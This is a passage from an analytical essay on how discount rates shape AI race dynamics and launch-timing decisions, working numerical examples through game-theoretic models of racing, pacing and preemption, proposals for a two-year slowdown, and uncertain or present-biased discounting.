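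Gan applies this result to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside audits but not the speed of development, so in his model it can improve safety without slowing the race. This conclusion concerns only the labs' incentives. The model leaves out the audits themselves, which might uncover a danger nobody had noticed.

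In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study other ways to change these incentives, through the price of compute and subsidies for safety. Gan's result suggests that a subsidy could reduce risk by less than the increase in safety spending implies, since labs may use some of the added safety to go faster.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would have no incentive to race in Gan's model. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger from one shared frontier, so all the labs would use the common hurdle of r. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which would restore some of the incentive to race. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

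### When firms can see each other stop

Gan's labs choose one speed and keep it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms respond to each other. Both firms develop at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped should continue only while its profit grows faster than the disaster hazard, however patient it is.

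If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, this rule also limits how long a race can last. Suppose each firm's own progress raises its profit by 8 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every year, reaching 8 percent after three years. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk. Both firms therefore stop after three years in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

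Competing firms still continue development for longer than is in their own interest. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 4 percent a year, each firm's profit rises by only 4 percent a year when both develop. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop after two years, when the hazard reached 4 percent a year. Without an agreement, they continue for a third year, which carries a 5.6 percent chance of disaster. Greater patience wouldn't remove that extra year, because the discount rate affects neither stopping date.

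Patience does matter when news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first must then wait, exposed to danger and losing ground, until its rival notices. Let α and β again be the rates at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's lowers it, and let λ be a constant hazard higher than α. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing forever can be an equilibrium if rivals notice a stop at a rate below

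rα/(λ − α + β)

With α at 8 percent, β at 4 percent and λ at 10 percent, the longest average delay that rules out an endless race is 15 years at a discount rate of 5 percent and 7.5 years at 10 percent. Impatient firms need faster news because stopping brings a safe income only after the rival has stopped too. The delays can be this long because an endless race is certain to end in disaster.

Doubts about whether the rival is willing to stop are a greater obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be of a type that never stops, and takes a year on average to notice if the other has stopped. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 5 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below 31 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the threshold is 44 percent. More patient firms are more willing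 to risk stopping first, but they still need some minimum confidence that the rival is willing to stop too.

The results also change if the danger continues after development stops, for example because the most advanced system stays in use. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. A firm should stop when its profit growth falls to

yearly increase in the hazard / (r + current hazard)

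Suppose the hazard is 2 percent and each further year of development would add 0.8 percentage points. The threshold is 11.4 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent, so a firm whose profit grows at 8 percent stops. At a discount rate of 10 percent the threshold is 6.7 percent, and the firm continues. A higher existing hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the hazard were already 6 percent, the firm would continue even at a discount rate of 5 percent, because it would have less future income to protect.

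### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms change their speed at any time, so they can punish a rival that breaks an informal agreement. This setup is also closer to what AI executives have proposed. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to pace development so that safety work could keep up.

In the model, safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. Both firms face a hazard of disaster only while the leading firm is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level with safety advance together at the same speed as safety.

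Suppose g is one half, and α and β are 8 and 4 percent as before. If both firms race, their profits grow at 4 percent a year. If both pace, their profits grow at 2 percent a year with no danger. If the hazard is constant above the safety line, there are three possibilities.

| Yearly hazard ahead of safety | What firms do in equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | They can't sustain pacing | Racing adds 2 points of growth, more than the hazard takes away |
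| 2 to 4 percent | They may race or pace | Each firm's best choice depends on what its rival will do |
| Above 4 percent | They can pace, but always racing isn't an equilibrium | Even against a rival that always races, slowing down for a while is worth the lost growth |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α. Neither contains the discount rate, because a firm that abandons pacing changes both the growth of its profit and its risk from then on, and with a constant hazard, discounting affects the two in the same proportion. This differs from many repeated games, where patient players cooperate more easily because cheating usually brings a quick gain and a later punishment.

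At levels of patience between the limits, we can't predict the outcome from patience alone. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for only a temporary reduction in risk. The outcome depends on whether each firm expects the other to slow down in response.

The discount rate matters again when the hazard grows as the firms move further ahead of safety. A patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. Fudenberg and Koh account for this with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it is under the growing hazard. The table uses their formula for a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.4 percentage points each year of racing.

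| Discount rate | Effective yearly hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.7 percent | Pacing, but not racing |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent | Either racing or pacing |
| 25 percent | 1.7 percent | Racing, and no lasting pacing |

When firms compete, patience alone can lead them to keep pace with safety instead of racing. At a 25 percent discount rate, if the firms start level with each other and with safety, every equilibrium is a permanent race, even when they can make threats based on the whole history of the game.

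Patience also matters when firms can hide their progress. Firms often develop a system internally well before they release it, so a rival may see only old capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks from pacing can then build a lead before its rival reacts. With a constant hazard of 3 percent and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is sustainable for lags of up to about 20 years at a discount rate of 5 percent, but only about 8 years at 10 percent, because a less patient firm gives more weight to the early profits from a hidden lead relative to the race that follows.

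I chose the growth rates and hazards only to make the calculation easy, so the lengths of these lags have no empirical basis. The more important result is that outside evaluators who report on internal models shorten the lag, which in these examples helps most when firms are impatient.

### When the shared disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, patience plays no part in the decision to deploy. Two players compare deploying AGI first with letting the other do so. If q is the chance that AGI is safe, V its value, D the cost of disaster to each player and I the cost of deployment, the payoffs in a race where the winner takes everything are

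Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. Leading is better whenever qV is greater than I. Suppose q is 80 percent, I is 1 and D is 100. A player prefers to lead if V exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds 26.25. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range without making either player more reluctant to deploy.

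Neither threshold contains a discount rate, and the paper states that the cancellation holds however patient the players are. But the cancellation requires the follower to face the same danger as the leader, at the same time. If a player's restraint would delay deployment or make it safer, the losses from disaster would no longer be equal.

Suppose that holding back gives the world one more year, after which the rival deploys with an 18 percent chance of disaster instead of 20 percent. A player then prefers to deploy first only if V exceeds 3.75 with no discounting, 4.4 at a discount rate of 3 percent, or 5.9 at 10 percent. A higher discount rate now favours waiting, because waiting delays a possible disaster and the player who waits gets none of the prize in either year.

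The cancellation therefore applies to the last moment of a race, when the rival is ready to deploy immediately. Gan's labs decide earlier, when each can still lower the total danger by slowing its own research. As a result, shared danger restrains them a little, though much less than it would under a common rule.

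## Testing whether the conclusion survives another discount rate

The discount rate hardly changes how fast the labs race in Gan's model, but in Bostrom's it can determine whether the planner launches at once or waits for more than a century. You can't tell from a result calculated at a single rate whether the model is sensitive to the rate. Five steps will usually be enough to find out.

| Step | How a failure shows in a paper |
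|---|---|
| Solve the model again at every rate its decision-makers could defend | The list of inputs has one value of r, and every result uses it |
| Find the rate at which the recommendation changes | The paper reports how r changes the payoff, but not where it changes the decision |
| Put back whatever people earn before AGI | The payoff is zero until AGI arrives, so never launching is worth nothing |
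| Vary r together with the rate of safety progress | Each input varies only while the other stays at its central value |
| Replace the constant rate | A rate measured over weeks or months discounts payoffs decades away |

The range of discount rates in the first step depends on who decides. Earlier evidence suggests roughly 0.1 to 3 percent for an impartial planner who measures wellbeing, and 3 to 12 percent for a company.

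Testing another discount rate requires finding the best policy again at that rate, as well as recalculating its value. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, uses one central rate and a higher one as a check. It notes that the rate enters twice, first when the modeller finds the best policy and again when the modeller values it. The rate also enters twice in the choice of a launch date for AGI. Suppose launching now carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and that chance falls by a tenth of its value each year. A planner who discounts at 3 percent should wait about eight years. At 10 percent, that eight-year plan is worth 0.35 of the prize, while launching almost immediately is worth 0.50. A modeller who only revalued the old plan would miss the change in the recommendation.

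*Critique my Model*, a forum post on what AGI would be worth to a purely selfish person, shows how much a tiny discount rate can matter. Its author expected a gigantic value but got a range of −300 to 1,600 years of healthy life. Discounting was one of the most influential inputs, and it changed the answer by less than 20 percent only when the rate was below 10^-13. The author later called the model somewhat outdated, so the range deserves little weight. The model also fails the third step, because it covers only futures in which AGI arrives and can't be used to compare them with a life without it.

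The fourth step can follow the method in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and recalculates the effect of a 12-month pause for each possible starting month. Without the rescaling, setting productivity to zero would also make full speed more dangerous, and the comparison would mix the effects of the two changes.

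Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for waiting, a lab that refuses to wait may be impatient or may think that safety work achieves little, so observing labs' behaviour can't replace this step.

Some results, such as the cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contain no discount rate. They pass the first two steps automatically, so the reader should check whether the options being compared put the danger at the same date.

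### A slowdown of two years

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to advance alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of success, and only the benefits after launch count. At discount rate r, a two-year delay multiplies the present value of those benefits by e^(-2r), so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 0.8e^(2r).

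| Discount rate | Chance of success needed after two years | Share of the risk that two years must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 80.2 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 percent | 81.6 percent | 8 percent |
| 3 percent | 84.9 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 97.7 percent | 89 percent |

The next table gives the highest discount rate at which the slowdown still pays, for three levels of risk today.

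| Share of the risk removed in two years | Risk of 5 percent | Risk of 20 percent | Risk of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 percent | 1.2 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 11.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.3 percent | 5.9 percent | 20.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.3 percent | 10.1 percent | 32.1 percent |

If "greatly reduce" means at least halving a risk of 20 percent, Amodei's claim holds at any discount rate up to 5.9 percent. That range includes the UK government's 3.5 percent and the median expert's 2 percent, but not the 12.2 percent that large American companies reported. At 12.2 percent, the slowdown wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. If the risk is only 5 percent, the claim holds only at much lower rates, because halving the risk adds just 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

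Amodei thinks a two-year slowdown would improve safety more now than it would have in 2023. A slowdown made little sense to him then because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but he considers current models a rich source of evidence. On his view, *a* in the formula for safety progress was low in 2023 and is high now.

Gan assumes that safety research makes very fast progress. In his calibration, a year of it at the usual share of compute cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. If a launch risk of 20 percent fell that fast, it would be below 3 percent after two years, and the slowdown would be worthwhile even at discount rates of almost 10 percent. But Gan fitted this speed to a judgement in the AI Futures Project's worked example, so his figure isn't independent evidence.

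In his general model, delay can also do harm. Suppose the danger comes only from having AI systems in use, and its rate is constant except for what safety knowledge removes. Another month of development then adds exposure and lowers the chance of survival, so no positive discount rate could make the delay worthwhile in a model that counts only the prize.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He and Amodei could both be right about what two years would achieve, since cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent, for example, would reduce it greatly without making it very small.

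Slow progress alone doesn't justify a long wait, however. Suppose safety work needs ten years to halve the risk. A two-year slowdown then lowers a 20 percent risk to 17.4 percent, which is worthwhile only at discount rates below 1.6 percent. At 3 percent, the planner should launch now. But if the risk starts at 75 percent, the same slow progress justifies a 13-year wait at that 3 percent rate. A long wait therefore requires a high starting risk, a low discount rate, or some value not counted in the prize.

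An auditor should also check that the proposed measures would produce the claimed delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that this would add about 3.5 to 5 months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. A five-month delay needs to raise the chance of success from 80 percent to only 81.0 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, or to 83.4 percent at 10 percent. The required increase is smaller because the delay is shorter, but researchers also get much less time.

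All these figures assume that competitors slow down together, since a lab that slowed down alone would face Gan's higher racing hurdle.

### Counting the people who live through the delay

During those two years, people go on living the lives they already have, and some of them die. Bostrom's model counts both. With his death rates, two years pay if the new chance of success is above

[(1 − p0) − (1 − D) × L0/L1] / D, where D = e^(-2(m0+r))

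L0 and L1 are again the discounted values of life without AGI and of life after a successful launch, and D is the weight left after two years of mortality and discounting. The table gives the required chance of success, again starting from 80 percent.

| Discount rate | Prize only | Life after AGI equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 80.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
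| 1 percent | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| 3 percent | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| 10 percent | 97.7 | 79.8 | 91.3 | Impossible |

A very patient planner now requires a larger benefit from the slowdown, because nearly 5 percent of people die during it in this model. If life after AGI is longer but no better, a higher discount rate makes the test easier to pass, as it did earlier when the effect changed direction. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the planner would wait even if safety work achieved nothing, because the next two years are worth so much compared with the centuries that follow.

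The death rate in this calculation is too high for such a short delay. Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates start low and rise with age. The 170,000 deaths a day he reports amount to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. If the formula uses 0.8 percent for the two years of waiting, the chance of success needed at a 3 percent discount rate falls from 82.8 to 79.9 percent if life after AGI is equally good, and from 86.1 to 83.1 percent if it is twice as good. In both cases, this correction changes the required chance more than raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 3 percent does.

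### When the rate itself is uncertain

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who can't choose between two discount rates should average the discount factors rather than the rates. This gives a lower rate for distant payoffs.

Suppose the right discount rate is constant and equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. For a payoff five years away, the discount factors are 0.951 and 0.705. Their average is 0.828, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 3.8 percent. For a payoff fifty years away, the factors are 0.607 and 0.030, and their average is equivalent to a constant rate of 2.3 percent. The equivalent rate is lower because the distant payoff is worth almost nothing at 7 percent, so nearly all its expected value comes from the case where the rate is 1 percent. Over still longer periods, the equivalent rate falls towards 1 percent.

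Tannira and Bettencourt derive a whole curve this way. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 percent, the average weight on a payoff t years away is 1/(1 + 0.04t). This is a hyperbola, the shape psychologists often fit to people's choices. It gives a payoff fifty years away a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.14 at a constant 4 percent.

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the gain needed to justify a two-year slowdown depends on when it begins. A slowdown that starts today has to raise the chance of success from 80 to 86.5 percent. Judged from today, one that starts in thirty years has to raise it only to 82.9 percent. A planner who expects to reach 85 percent would therefore judge the later slowdown worthwhile in advance.

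Whether the planner still wants the slowdown in year 30 depends on what the uncertainty is about. If people have argued for thirty years about the right pure time preference and learned nothing, the odds are still equal, so the requirement returns to 86.5 percent and the planner cancels the slowdown. If the two rates are possible hazards of extinction, thirty years of survival are evidence for the lower one. Its probability rises from 50 to 86 percent, the requirement stays at 82.9 percent, and the planner keeps to the plan.

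Weitzman's method also depends on the uncertainty persisting. If the rate were redrawn at random each year as either 1 or 7 percent, the combined rate would stay just below 4 percent forever.

Christian Gollier, another economist, raised a deeper objection in 2004. If returns of 1 and 7 percent are equally likely, we can average the future value of an investment made today instead of the present value of a later payment. An investment of 1 then has an expected value of 17.4 after fifty years, which implies a rate of 5.7 percent, and the rate rises as the period gets longer. Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two methods in 2010 by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth to people under each return. Both methods then give a declining rate when the uncertainty is permanent. A modeller who uses a declining rate for money should therefore state how rich people would be under each possible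 return.

### Present bias can cause delay or haste

A declining rate can also come from a special preference for the present. In the standard version, which David Laibson used in "Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting" (1997), a person discounts later years exponentially and then multiplies everything after today by a second constant.

Suppose a launch brings an immediate loss of 10 and a gain of 13 a year later. At a 3 percent discount rate, the later gain is worth 12.6 today, so an exponential discounter launches for a net gain of 2.6. Someone who also multiplies everything in the future by 0.7 values the later gain at 8.8, which is less than the loss of 10, and doesn't launch. The same person would still plan to launch next year, because the loss and the gain would then both be in the future, the factor of 0.7 would apply to both, and the launch would be worth 1.8 today. The calculation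 is the same every year, so this person always intends to launch the following year and never does.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that people might keep postponing the launch of AGI each time the planned date arrives. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. An exponential discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain the swimmer's delay. Bostrom expects competition to prevent repeated postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

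He adds that delay could be endless without any individual being inconsistent, if the people in charge always came from a group that gained by waiting for decades. But under his own timing rule, each new group with the same life expectancy and preferences would launch at the same level of risk, so with steady safety progress one of them would eventually launch. Delay would last for ever only if progress stopped while the risk was still too high, or if each group was more cautious than the last.

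Present bias causes haste when the gain comes before the loss. Suppose a launch brings 10 at once and causes a loss of 13 a year later. The exponential discounter values the loss at 12.6 and doesn't launch, but the present-biased person values it at 8.8 and does. A year earlier, that person would have planned not to launch, because the gain and the loss would both have been in the future.

Whether decision-makers delay or hurry therefore depends on which harms and benefits fall on them, and when. A regulator has a reason to procrastinate if blame for a bad launch would come immediately but the cures AGI makes possible would arrive years later. A company that earns revenue on the first day and faces the damage later has a reason to hurry. A model that assigns all harms and benefits to one date can't represent either problem.

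Rules fixed in advance can help prevent both haste and endless delay. A waiting period like Amodei's binds a company before it has a model it is tempted to rush, provided the company can't waive the rule once that model exists. To limit delay, an authority could commit to approving a system once it passes agreed tests.

### Tying the rate to the pace of change

Another alternative to a constant rate is to discount more heavily in years when the world is expected to change more. The rate would rise as AGI approached and fall once technological change slowed. Like any rate tied to calendar years, it needn't cause preference reversals.

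Suppose the discount rate climbs steadily from 2 percent today to 10 percent in year 10, when AGI arrives, then falls steadily to 0.5 percent by year 20 and stays there. A payoff in year 10 gets a weight of 0.55, and one in year 100 gets 0.22. With a constant rate of 5 percent, the weights are 0.61 and 0.007. The changing rate gives the payoff in year 10 slightly less weight than the constant rate does, but it gives the payoff in year 100 about 30 times as much.

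The argument for a discount rate that is high during the transition to AGI and lower afterwards is that discount rates often reflect uncertainty, which grows faster when the world changes faster. A plan for a stable decade is more likely to work than one for a decade in which AI transforms the economy. If AGI also led to lasting institutions or values, the world afterwards might be easier to predict than the transition, and a high constant rate would overstate how much uncertainty each later century adds.

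That last condition is speculative, because nobody knows whether institutions or values would become fixed after AGI. Even if they did, the world would probably still be harder to predict a billion years ahead than a thousand. Ignorance is also a weak reason to discount wellbeing in general. It justifies a lower weight if the benefit may never arrive, but not if the future might just as easily turn out better than expected.

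For launch decisions, the larger difficulty is that a slowdown changes the pace of change. In the example, the rate averages 6 percent over ten years. If the same change took twelve years, the average would be 5 percent, and the total discount before AGI would be the same. A two-year slowdown would then not reduce the discounted value of the prize, so in a model that counts only the prize, any improvement on an 80 percent chance of success would justify it. But if the modeller keeps the rates fixed to calendar years, the chance of success must rise to 96 percent to justify delaying AGI from year 10 to year 12.

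A modeller who uses this kind of rate must specify which version applies, and that choice can determine the recommendation before any evidence about safety comes in. The pace of change also overlaps with the catastrophe probability and, in consumption models, with the growth term in the Ramsey rule. When the decision sets the pace, each of these effects needs its own term, as does any other hazard the decision can change.
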